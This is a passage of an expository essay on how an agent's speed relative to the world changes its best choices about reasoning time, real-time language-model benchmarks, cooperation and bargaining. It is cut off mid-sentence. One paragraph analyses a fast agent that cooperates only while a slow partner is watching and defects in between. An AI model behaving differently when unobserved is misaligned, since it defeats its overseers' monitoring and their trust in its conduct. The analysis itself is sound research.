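The calculation above is a special case of the theory in Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats a computation as a kind of action. The benefit of a computation is the expected value of the action the agent will choose after it, minus the expected value of the action the agent would choose now. The *value of computation* is this benefit minus what the agent loses through the delay. The agent should act as soon as no available computation has a positive value.

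A computation benefits an agent only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent believes that action A is worth 10 and that action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. It would choose A now. Working out B's true worth takes five seconds, and each second of delay reduces the payoff by 0.5. Half the time the agent would find that B is worth 12 and switch to it, so its average payoff before subtracting the delay would be 11. The computation would therefore add 1 on average, but the delay would subtract 2.5, so the agent should act at once. If the agent ran more than 2.5 times as fast (k > 2.5), the computation would take less than two seconds and the delay would subtract less than 1, so the agent should do the computation first.

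Now suppose B is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9. The agent would choose A whatever it found out, so the computation has no benefit and isn't worth doing at any speed. Running the agent faster shortens the delay caused by thinking but doesn't raise the benefit. A fast agent facing easy choices should mostly act straight away, much as a slow one would.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald therefore use approximations, such as assuming that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. This assumption can make an agent stop thinking too early. Two computations may change its choice only when done together, and an agent that evaluates them one at a time would do neither. A faster agent can evaluate longer sequences of computations in the same time, so it may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

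Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by judging the whole program instead of each computation. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program on the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environment. The score already reflects any time the program spends deciding what to think about. As with the mail sorter, the best program can change when the machine gets faster. Among programs that think about the share for a fixed number of steps, the bounded-optimal one takes 69 steps on the original machine and 462 on a machine 100 times as fast.

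This standard doesn't count the time it takes to find the program. A designer with plenty of time can work out the best one beforehand, but an agent that has just moved to a faster machine may have to find it while the profit shrinks.

Extra speed can also make up for not knowing how long there is to think. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs a series of procedures, giving each twice as much time as the one before. Suppose the procedures take 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on seconds. If an interruption comes just before the 8-second procedure finishes, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the best finished answer comes from the 4-second procedure. After the first second, the program always has an answer from a procedure at least a quarter as long as the time elapsed. If longer procedures give better answers, the program running on a machine four times as fast therefore does at least as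 well as one on the original machine that knew the deadline in advance.

### When a language model should stop reasoning

In the share example, quality rises smoothly with thought, but language models often reason at length before they answer, so an interruption may leave them with no answer at all. Wen, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), using three small games called the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In *Freeway*, the player crosses a busy road; in *Snake*, it collects food that soon disappears; and in *Overcooked*, it cooks alongside a partner. Each game advances one step whenever the model has produced a set number of tokens, so raising that number from 4,000 to 32,000 has the same effect as running the model eight times faster.

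One set of tests ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning on and off. The table gives its scores, from 0 to 1, on the hardest version of each game. Without extended reasoning, its answers were short enough to fit every allowance, so its scores didn't change.

| Tokens per game step | *Freeway*, reasoning on | *Snake*, reasoning on | *Overcooked*, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
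| 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 16,000 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 32,000 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Any, with reasoning off | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

In all three games, the model did better with quick answers at 8,000 tokens per step and with long reasoning at 32,000. The model and the games stayed the same, so relative speed alone determined which strategy was better.

The switch is sharp because unfinished reasoning was almost worthless. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, averaged 0.01 when cut off after 4,000 tokens, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning. The share example also has a sharp switch if partial thought is useless. Suppose the agent can guess instantly with a quality of 0.3, or think for 500 steps to reach a quality of 1, with nothing useful in between. It should complete all 500 steps if exp(−5/k) is greater than 0.3, which means a speed k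 above 4.2, and guess at lower speeds.

A model can also combine the two strategies. Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker runs one copy that plans at length and another that reads the plan so far and chooses a move at every step. In the same tests, it scored 0.64 in *Freeway* at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.47 for quick answers and 0.10 for reasoning alone. At 4,000, it did about as well as quick answers in *Freeway* and *Snake* and slightly worse in *Overcooked*. At 32,000, it scored 0.57 in *Snake*, below the 0.74 for reasoning alone. So combining the strategies seems most useful at intermediate speeds, although AgileThinker also has the advantage of two copies working in parallel.

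These models were so slow that a person playing *Snake* at their pace would find it almost motionless. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token, so when they repeated some tests in real time, they let each game step last about six minutes.

### The same models on different clocks

For *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built faster-moving tasks. They ran 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, and 20 games on three clocks. The paused clock stops while the model thinks. The wall clock keeps running for as long as the model actually takes, including delays at the company that runs it. The token clock adds simulated time for each token, so differences in hardware don't affect the results but longer reasoning still takes more time.

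Claude Opus 5, set to high reasoning effort, completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock. On the wall clock it completed 14% in one run and 12% in each of two others. It took about five seconds per decision, while the tasks supplied a new screenshot every second.

The token clock shows more clearly how the best amount of thought depends on speed. At 64 tokens per simulated second, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its success from 44% to 30%. On the paused clock, where thinking took no simulated time, the same change raised it from 62% to 70%. The prompt stated which clock applied, so the model could have shortened its reasoning, but it evidently didn't shorten it enough.

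Another model, Kimi-K3, raised its success rate from 24% to 36% on the token clock when it reasoned more. On the wall clock, its success rate averaged 13% at low effort and 7% at high effort, where each decision took about seven seconds. With only 50 tasks, the 12-point gain on the token clock is six tasks, so small changes in these figures may be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues also kept reasoning effort low and varied how many tokens a model could produce per simulated second. Doubling this rate is equivalent to doubling k for the model's computation, but screenshots still arrived once per simulated second. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

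| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | No time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |

Claude Opus 5 improved with each doubling of speed, and Kimi-K3 made nearly all its gains between 64 and 128 tokens per second. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed, which suggests that delay was not its main problem even at the slowest rate. At low effort, no model completed more than 62% of the tasks even when thinking took no time, so extra speed would not have prevented many of the failures.

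An AI judge assigned a main cause to 2,326 of the failures on the wall clock. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long. In a game of Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but kept checking coordinates and answered after 12.5. Another 13% came from acting when the model should have waited, or the reverse. Three models with no adjustable reasoning effort almost never thought for too long, but made the second mistake in 26% of their failures.

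Pan and colleagues gave their own set of 180 game tasks almost the same name, RealtimeBench. Their comparison of the slow GPT-6.1-sol with the fast Jev used 60 of these tasks, and they also ran the games at 1.5 times and twice normal speed. The averages across the six types of game, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
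| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in every paused game except *River*, a shooting game. At normal speed, its answers already came so late that making the games faster hardly changed its average. Faster games hurt Jev more. In *Snake*, where its typical answer took 0.33 seconds, its score fell from 15.0 at normal speed (a move every 0.67 seconds) to 1.7 at double speed (a move every 0.33 seconds).

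GPT-6.1-sol took about 36 times as long as Jev to answer. If it ran 36 times faster, it would answer about as quickly as Jev, and its paused scores suggest that it would then be the better player in most of these games. An owner with the same goal would therefore do better with Jev on today's hardware and probably with GPT-6.1-sol on much faster hardware.

These experiments are good evidence that the best choice among a few existing models or settings depends on relative speed, but weaker evidence about the best strategy an agent could have. A fall from 70% to 14% shows that a policy suits a paused world better than a moving one, but not what the model should do in the moving one. Most of the models also think slowly compared with their tasks, and pausing the clock tests only the limit where thought takes no time. None of the experiments covers an agent that can think for thousands of steps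 between one event and the next.

Training a model at different speeds comes closer to finding the best strategy for each. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* compares versions of one small language model, Qwen3-4B, in *Frogger* and *Snake*. The version trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when its allowance fell from 400 to 50 tokens per game step. The version trained under gradually increasing time pressure lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one. Since both began as the same model, most of the difference must come from what they learned.

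Another version learned to answer without reasoning. Even at 50 tokens per step, the versions that had learned to reason under time pressure did at least as well. This agrees with the share example, in which the best number of steps becomes small for a slow agent but never reaches zero. The result may not hold for every task, because some agents can guess well without thinking.

### Trading accuracy for speed

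An agent's owner can also make it faster by simplifying its computations. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* by comparing Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes and storing the numbers inside them with fewer bits. Using fewer bits saves time but can introduce errors.

The first test simulated rapid share trading using one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon. The 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2% with 16-bit numbers, taking 1,302 milliseconds per decision, and 23.1% with 8-bit numbers, taking 801 milliseconds. Since 8-bit numbers usually cause little loss of accuracy, this is close to running the same agent 1.6 times faster. The researchers then reduced some layers to 4 bits, which raised the return to 26.5% at 713 milliseconds. Reducing more layers cut the return to 12.9% at 623 milliseconds and to zero at 558.

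The 7-billion-parameter model did worse when it traded faster, losing 3.3% at 619 milliseconds per decision and 12.9% at 394. Kang and colleagues suggest that faster responses can increase the rate of loss when the decisions are bad. This is consistent with the copying argument for fast agents, which concerns the best policy available at each speed. This model kept much the same policy and lost more money by acting sooner on bad judgements. The simulation also used a fixed formula to give faster traders better prices, so the researchers chose how much to reward speed.

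Their other test used the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, did best. Compressed versions of this model played against its 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds per move. They won 72.5% of matches at 222 milliseconds per move, 80% at 200, and only 12.5% at 178, where the compression had damaged the model's decisions. The game can carry out only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. An agent that could choose a move in 20 milliseconds should therefore spend the rest of the 200 thinking further.

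Whether a model should skip reasoning to act sooner depends on how much accuracy it would lose. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests decisions about text that keeps changing. Without reasoning, a model called Terra answered 0.77 seconds faster at the median. It still made 81.9% of its decisions correctly in untimed tests, and its timed score rose. Another model, Luna, became 1.13 seconds faster, but its untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points and its timed score dropped to 30.9%.

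Compressing a model or removing its reasoning changes its policy, so its owner gives up quality to get speed. A pure speed-up, such as faster hardware, avoids this loss and lets the agent act sooner, think further or do some of both.

### Thinking instead of trying

When an agent is much faster than its surroundings, physical actions take up most of its time. It can then gain by working out in advance what a slower agent would find out by trying, if it knows enough about the world to do so.

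Suppose a robot wants to throw a ball into a bin as soon as possible. This example also uses invented numbers. Each throw takes T seconds, including fetching the ball, at any processor speed. If the robot thinks for n steps before each throw, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−n/c), and for simplicity it learns nothing from a miss. The expected time until it succeeds is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success:

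(T + nd/k)/(1 − exp(−n/c))

This is smallest when

exp(n/c) = 1 + n/c + kT/(cd)

With T = 10 seconds, c = 100 and d = 0.1 as before, the best plans are:

| k | Steps of thought per throw | Thinking time per throw | Average number of throws | Average time until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 11.5 s | 1.47 | 31.5 s |
| 10 | 261 | 2.6 s | 1.08 | 13.6 s |
| 100 | 466 | 0.47 s | 1.01 | 10.6 s |
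| 1,000 | 692 | 0.07 s | 1.001 | 10.1 s |

The fast robot thinks roughly four times as long by its own count and almost never needs a second throw. At k = 100, a throw takes nearly 17 subjective minutes, so it makes sense to spend a few hundred steps making sure it succeeds. If the robot kept to 115 steps, it would need an average of 14.8 seconds instead of 10.6. But no speed-up can bring the time below the 10 seconds a single throw takes.

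More thinking can't make up for information the robot lacks. Suppose the bin's lid is unreliable, so that even a perfect throw goes in only half the time. The best number of steps per throw stays the same, because the lid halves the chance of success whatever the robot does. At k = 100, the robot now needs an average of about two throws, taking 21 seconds in all. If a miss revealed how the lid works, an early throw might be more useful than further thought. A fast agent would then do best to use trials for questions it can't answer by computing, and simulate everything else.

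Computer games are unusually well suited to this because they can serve as their own simulators. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. Between games, the teacher studied Jev's failures, went back to saved moments in paused or slowed games and tried other moves. It then wrote instructions for Jev. In *Mario*, for example, Jev learned to release the jump button before starting another jump. Jev also tested draft instructions at its normal speed, and the researchers adopted them only if they improved Jev's scores on separate tasks.

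The two kinds of practice worked best together. Jev's average started at 13.5. After one round in which the teacher only read about the failures and wrote advice, it was 13.1. It was 14.1 when the teacher could test other moves in paused games, and 13.1 when Jev could test the advice at full speed. With both kinds of practice, it rose to 19.4, and a second round raised it to 24.2. The amount of practice differed between these versions, so part of the gain may come from more practice.

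These results suggest that thinking about past failures is not enough unless the agent can check its conclusions. Practice in a paused game made some of those checks easy, but advice also had to work with Jev's actual delays, and only live play could test that. Checking would be even harder for a physical robot. It can't return a dropped ball to a saved position, and its simulator never matches the real world exactly, so it needs some real-time trials however fast it thinks.

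## Cooperating and bargaining with slower agents

A clock discounter can copy its slower self, so it can't lose by running faster if the rest of the world reacts only to what it does. But other agents also react to what they expect it to do, and a faster agent can do more.

Suppose two delivery robots arrive at opposite ends of a corridor that has room for one. If both drive in, they jam and lose 10 each. If one drives in and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both give way, they get 2 each. When the robots run at the same speed, each has to choose before it sees the other move. In the symmetric equilibrium, each drives in with probability 2/13 and gets 1.85 on average. Now suppose one robot is sped up enough to see the other start moving and still stop in time. The slow robot can then always drive in, knowing that the fast one will give way and get 1. If the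 fast robot secretly went back to driving in with probability 2/13, it would do worse, because the slow robot would still drive in and they would sometimes jam. To do better, the fast robot would have to convince the slow one in advance that it would choose without looking.

When only one agent speeds up, the others still take the same number of seconds to react, so the faster agent can take many more steps before they respond.

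### A partner that takes 100 seconds to notice

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The following example and its numbers are invented. Each agent earns 3 a second while both cooperate and 1 a second while both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner earns 5 a second, and the partner earns nothing. The game has no end date. The slow partner cooperates at first, takes D seconds to notice a defection, and then defects for good.

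If the fast agent discounts at a rate r per second, cooperating forever is worth 3/r. If it defects, it earns 5 a second for D seconds and 1 a second afterwards, which is worth

(5(1 − exp(−rD)) + exp(−rD))/r

Cooperation is worth at least as much if 3 ≥ 5 − 4exp(−rD), which simplifies to

exp(−rD) ≥ 0.5

Defecting gains 2 a second until the partner notices and loses 2 a second from then on. The agent should therefore cooperate if at least half the weight it gives to the future falls after the partner notices.

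With r = 0.001 and D = 100, exp(−rD) is 0.905, so the agent cooperates at its original speed. A clock discounter also cooperates at every other speed, because k doesn't appear in the condition. For a step discounter, the condition becomes exp(−0.1k) ≥ 0.5, so it defects above k = ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9. The partner could keep it cooperating at higher speeds by noticing a defection within 693/k seconds. At k = 1,000, the partner would need an automatic monitor that reacts in about 0.7 seconds.

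The step discounter has even less reason to cooperate with a partner that goes back to cooperating after a fixed period of punishment. At k = 1, 111 seconds of punishment is enough to make defection unprofitable. At k = 5, the punishment has to last 209 seconds, and above k = 6.9 no punishment is long enough.

Speed has the opposite effect on the slow partner, because the fast agent notices the partner's defections sooner. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 seconds to notice at its original speed, and the partner also discounts at 0.001 per second. The partner's discount factor over that delay is exp(−1), or about 0.37, which is too low to keep it from defecting. Once k is above 1.44, the agent notices soon enough to deter it. So a clock discounter and its partner can cooperate whenever k is above 1.44, but a step discounter and its partner can cooperate only when k is between 1.44 and 6.9.

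The clock discounter's reliability depends on the gain from defecting staying at 5 a second. If defecting means copying a partner's files or placing trades against it, a faster agent may gain more in the same 100 seconds. Suppose this gain grows in proportion to k while the other payoffs stay the same. The clock discounter then defects when 5k is above 22, which happens at k ≈ 4.4. This is a lower k than the one at which the step discounter defects in the original game.

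### When both sides speed up

If the partner speeds up by the same factor k, it notices a defection in D/k seconds. For two clock discounters, the condition becomes exp(−rD/k) ≥ 0.5, which gets easier to meet as k rises. For two step discounters, the two factors of k cancel, so the condition stays the same.

This assumes that each side can see clearly what the other did. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separate three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. The three are equivalent only if observation is perfect, because otherwise a shorter period also contains less evidence about what the other side did.

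In another invented example, two partners in the same dilemma can't see each other's choices, only their joint output, which varies by chance. They decide every 100 seconds, and if one of them defects for that long, output falls by two standard deviations. As with short steps in learning, shortening the period shrinks the effect of defecting faster than it shrinks the noise, so output falls by only 0.63 standard deviations over 10 seconds and 0.2 over one second.

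The partners agree to defect for good if output in any period drops below some threshold. Let p₁ be the chance of this if one of them defects and p₀ the chance of a false alarm if both cooperate. To deter defection, the extra risk p₁ − p₀ has to cost a defector at least the 2 a second it gains. Honest partners run the risk p₀ of the same loss, so their average payoff is at most

3 − 2p₀/(p₁ − p₀)

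A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer relative to true ones, but it also deters less. A threshold that deters defection exists only if p₁ − 2p₀ can reach exp(rh) − 1, where h is the time between decisions. The table gives the best average payoff with r = 0.001 at the original speed. A payoff of 1 means the partners can't sustain any cooperation.

| k, for both partners | Time between decisions | Two clock discounters | Two step discounters |
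|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 s | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 100 s | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 10 s | 2.59 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 s | 1 | 1 |

The clock discounters do best at an intermediate speed. When they are slow, a defector profits for too long before the other agent can respond, and when they are fast, they have to judge each other on so little evidence that false alarms cancel the whole benefit of cooperating. Only the second effect applies to the step discounters, because speeding them up worsens the evidence for each decision without changing their patience per decision.

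Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove a much more general result of this kind. Two firms sell the same product and would like to restrict output to keep the price high, but each sees only a noisy market price that depends on their total output. If the noise arrives continuously and the firms can respond quickly enough, collusion becomes impossible, even if the firms can pay each other or treat each other unequally. Anyone who looked at the price could tell whether the firms were colluding, but the firms can't detect a small amount of cheating in the latest instant quickly enough. As in the clock discounters' column, the most profitable period between decisions is neither very long nor very short.

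Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why fast firms can't solve this problem just by acting like slow ones and judging each other on a whole month's prices. Halfway through the month, each firm can see how the review is likely to go. If the price has been high, a firm can cheat with little risk of a price war. If it has been low, each firm expects the other to help bring it back up, so both cheat more from the start. Copying a slower agent therefore doesn't work here unless both firms can bind themselves not to react.

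Producers of lysine, an amino acid, found a way around the problem. They first tried to collude by setting a target price, but failed, partly because they couldn't tell who was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Two fast agents could likewise ask a third party to hold back information and release it in batches, ideally with separate figures for each agent.

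Whether fast partners can cooperate also depends on the kind of evidence they get. In the model by Pearce and his co-authors, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe it, evidence arrives as occasional separate events. If these are good events that cooperation makes more common, fast partners can't cooperate, because most short periods contain no event whether or not anyone defects. If they are bad events that defection makes more common, some cooperation survives. Suppose the two partners in the dilemma have an accident every 1,000 seconds on average if both cooperate and every 200 seconds if one defects. If they check often and end their cooperation after one accident in three, chosen at random, neither gains by defecting and they average 2.5 a second. Two clock discounters can sustain this cooperation at any higher speed. Step discounters have to react to a larger share of accidents as they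 speed up, and above k = 3 even reacting to every accident is not enough.

### Experiments with near-continuous play

In the early 1990s, airlines began using a computerised system to change prices quickly and watch their rivals' prices. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep fares high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, cite this case as a reason to test whether fast reactions encourage cooperation. They paired students at random for 60-second games in which mutual cooperation paid 10 points and a player who cooperated against a defector got nothing. The payoffs for mutual defection and for defecting against a cooperator varied. In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw the other's switch within 50 milliseconds. In a second version, the game was split into eight equal subperiods,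 and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each one. In a third, they saw them only at the end of the game. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once players had some experience.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
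| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Textbook theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games because they have a known end. Each player should defect just before the other does, and this reasoning carries back from the last moment to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the results by how little a player loses by waiting too long to defect. If the other player defects first, the loss is at most (x + y − 10)τ, where x and y are the payoffs in the table's first two columns and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the game. Players typically reacted to a defection in 0.62 seconds, or about 1% of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who waits too long therefore loses at most 0.12 points out of about 10, while a player who defects too early can lose several points.

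Friedman and Oprea used this to derive a formula for the median cooperation rate, 1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y). They tested it in new sessions with payoffs of 18 and 4 and between 2 and 60 subperiods. The formula predicts no cooperation with 4 subperiods, 47% with 8, 86% with 30 and 93% with 60. The results followed these predictions closely, which is better evidence for the theory than its fit to the first sessions. But the formula comes from one of many possible equilibria, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that they don't fully justify choosing it.

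Going from 4 to 60 subperiods is equivalent to making both players 15 times faster in a game that ends at a fixed time. If the game had always ended after eight choices, regardless of speed, τ would have stayed at one eighth, and the formula predicts no change. The experiment therefore supports the result for two clock discounters who can see each other's actions.

Some players defected and returned to cooperation before the other player could react, sometimes many times in a row. Friedman and Oprea call this "blitzing". It earned a fraction of a cent each time, and few players did it consistently, but it would matter more against a slow partner. Suppose the slow partner in the earlier dilemma observes the fast agent for one second in every hundred and can't see what it did in between. The fast agent would earn 4.98 a second by cooperating only while it is observed. A clock discounter would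 do this as readily as a step discounter, so it is reliable only if its defections leave a trace.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, varied how the game ended. In their main sessions, 192 participants played 23 games each, always with a new partner, and could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Games lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time averaging 20 or 60 seconds. In the 60-second games, the median participant cooperated 84.0% of the time with a fixed ending and 84.8% with a random one. In the 20-second games, the median was 79.2% with a fixed ending but only 47.0% with a random one. Players in the fixed 60-second games also learned to put off their final defection. Cooperation ended about 18 seconds before the finish in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five. In experiments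 with separate rounds, players usually learn to defect earlier.

A constant chance that the game ends each instant works like clock discounting, at a rate of 0.05 per second when games last 20 seconds on average. In those games, players who met a defector took about 1.6 seconds to stop cooperating, which gives a discount factor of exp(−0.05 × 1.6), or about 0.92. The payoffs give a threshold of 0.5, as in the earlier dilemma, so cooperation should have been easy to sustain, yet many participants didn't cooperate. Passing the threshold means that cooperation can last once it has started, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will start cooperating.

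Bigoni and colleagues think the difference came from learning. Many games with a random ending lasted only a few seconds, and defecting from the start paid well in those games, so participants were slow to learn that cooperation paid better overall. In extra sessions, 48 participants played games of the same varied lengths but knew each length in advance. Average cooperation was 57.1%, compared with 52.3% when the ending was random and 63.3% when every game lasted 20 seconds.

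Everyone in both experiments played at human speed and could see the other player's choices. The results are good evidence about partners who speed up together, but neither experiment paired a fast agent with a slow partner.

### Dividing a gain with a slower partner

Agents that cooperate may still have to agree on how to divide the gains. In the standard model, the alternating-offers game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, one side proposes a split. The other either accepts at once, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer after a delay.

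Suppose a fast agent and a slow one are dividing a gain of 1. The fast agent takes a seconds to prepare a counter-offer and discounts at a rate f per second. The slow agent takes b seconds and discounts at a rate s. Let x be the fast agent's share when it makes the offer and y its share when the slow agent does. Each side offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless. The slow agent could refuse and get 1 − y after b seconds, so

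1 − x = exp(−sb)(1 − y)

The fast agent could refuse and get x after a seconds, so

y = exp(−fa)x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − exp(−sb))/(1 − exp(−sb − fa))

When the response times are short, exp(−z) is close to 1 − z, so both x and y approach

sb/(sb + fa)

Each side's bargaining power therefore depends on how much it loses by refusing an offer. If the agents have the same discount rate and the same response time, each gets half. If the first agent then runs nine times faster and discounts by the clock, f stays the same and a falls to b/9, so its share rises to 9/10. With r = 0.001 and b = 90 seconds, its exact share is 0.904 if it makes the first offer and 0.895 if the slow agent does.

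A step discounter gains nothing from running faster, because it replies in a ninth of the time but discounts each second at nine times the rate. The product fa is unchanged, so x and y don't change either. This holds exactly for every k, even when the response times are long.

Both results assume that the fast agent's whole response time shrinks. Suppose instead that its owner has to approve each counter-offer, which takes 30 of the original 90 seconds however fast the agent runs. The table shows the fast agent's share when the discount rate is low enough for the short-response formula to hold.

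| k | Clock discounter | Half the discount rate runs by steps | Step discounter | Clock discounter, 30 s for approval | Step discounter, 30 s for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

With the approval step, the clock discounter can't get more than three quarters. Speed makes the step discounter worse off, because each refusal makes it wait 30 seconds, and the faster it runs, the more of its own steps it discounts over that wait. The step discounter would do better to let someone slower negotiate for it.

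The reason for the agents' hurry can also change the result. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) treats the risk that negotiations break down as a separate source of bargaining power. Suppose the agents don't discount, but the deal may collapse at a constant rate per second, for example because a buyer might leave. The fast agent then gets 0.9 at k = 9, because it spends less time exposed to the risk when it refuses an offer. If each refusal instead carries the same risk of ending the talks, however quickly the counter-offer follows, speed brings no advantage and the agents get half each.

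Outside options, commitment and private information, which Muthoo also covers, can each limit what a fast agent gets. If the slow agent could get 0.3 from someone else, it will refuse anything less, so a clock discounter at k = 9 gets 0.7 instead of 0.9. The slow agent could also make one offer and then become unreachable for a day. A step discounter that runs a thousand times faster and discounts at 5% per subjective year should then accept anything above about 87% of what it expects to get when the slow agent returns.

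The formula also assumes that both sides know each other's response times and discount rates. If they don't, a step discounter would gain by passing as a clock discounter, which could demand 0.9. Its partner can test for this by making it wait, since a true clock discounter loses much less by waiting.

Real negotiators may not take turns. *Emergence and nonemergence of alternating offers in bilateral bargaining* (2009) examines a model in which each player chooses whether to try to make the next offer, and succeeds only if the other doesn't try. A faster agent may be able to try more often. In a simpler model, each side gets frequent chances to make an offer at random moments, and the faster agent gets k times as many as the other side. The faster agent receives k/(k + 1) of the gain if it discounts by clock time, and half if it discounts by its own steps.

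A deadline can give the fast agent nearly everything, even if it discounts by steps. Suppose the gain disappears in 60 seconds, and the slow agent needs 90 seconds to prepare a counter-offer but can accept at once. The fast agent can offer 0.01, and the slow agent should accept because the alternative is nothing. To use this advantage, the fast agent must know how many seconds are left and how long its partner takes to reply.

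## Whether the agent knows how fast it is running

A fast bargainer can use a deadline against its partner only if it knows how many of its own steps fit into the time left. Most of the strategies worked out so far also depend on k, including how long to think, how to rescale γ and whether to start a job at all. A designer who knows the hardware can build the right k into the policy. But if someone moves a finished agent to a faster machine, the agent has to work out the new k itself or keep following the best strategy for its old speed.

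A few policies work even if the agent doesn't know k. For example, an agent that asks its operating system to wake it when a message arrives will respond at the right moment whatever its speed.

### How an agent could tell

An agent can measure its speed most directly by reading a clock twice and counting its steps in between. Suppose it used to take 10 steps a second. If it now counts 5,000 steps while the clock advances by 10 seconds, it is taking 500 a second, so its speedup k is 50. The clock has to run independently of the processor. A counter that goes up by one at every step speeds up with the agent, so it would always give k = 1.

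Timestamps on messages, files and logs contain the same information, and the agent doesn't have to ask for it. Once it works out k from two timestamps, it can keep time by counting its steps until the next one, as long as its speed stays steady.

An agent without a clock can estimate its speed from the pace of outside events. If letters reach a mail sorter at random, once every four seconds on average, an agent running at its original speed expects about 40 steps between letters. If it counts an average of 2,000, it can infer that k is about 50. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of letters, so a hundred letters give k to within about 10%. A drop in the rate of mail would look the same as a speed-up, so the agent should compare several unrelated processes before trusting the result.

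Finally, an agent can have a belief about its speed from training. This belief is all it has to go on before its first observation, and the belief becomes outdated when the hardware changes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, notes that some providers now offer the same language model at different speeds, so no single speed stored in the model can be right for every customer.

### Running at 50 and planning for 1

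Suppose the agent that used to take 10 steps a second now runs at k = 50 but still believes that k is 1, so it counts its steps and converts them to seconds at the old rate.

| | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Steps available before a deadline in 60 seconds | 600 | 30,000 |
| Time needed for a job of 6,000 steps | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Checks on a 10-minute process, once a minute | 10 | 500 |
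| Time until it gives up on a partner that hasn't replied | 20 minutes | 24 seconds |

The agent turns down the 6,000-step job because it expects to miss the deadline, although it could finish with 48 seconds to spare. If it takes a smaller job, it stops after 600 steps and submits its work 1.2 seconds after starting. It also queries the slow process too often and gives up on a partner that would have replied in a minute.

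An agent can lose more by overestimating its speed than by underestimating it. In the example of the underpriced share, where the available profit shrinks by about 10% a second, an agent at k = 50 should think for 393 steps and earn 0.91 of the original profit. If it believes k is 1, it stops after 69 steps and earns 0.49, a little under half less than it could have earned. An agent at k = 1 that believes k is 50 thinks for 393 steps, which takes it 39 seconds, and earns 0.02 when it could have earned 0.25, a loss of more than 90%. Until it has read a clock, an agent facing this kind of problem should lean towards assuming it is slow.

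### Forecasts that run long

The evidence on whether existing agents know their own speed comes from language models, which have no built-in clock and can learn the time only from text or tools. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and timed them on the same tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. The tasks ranged from science questions to software projects, and each model worked as a coding agent that could run programs.

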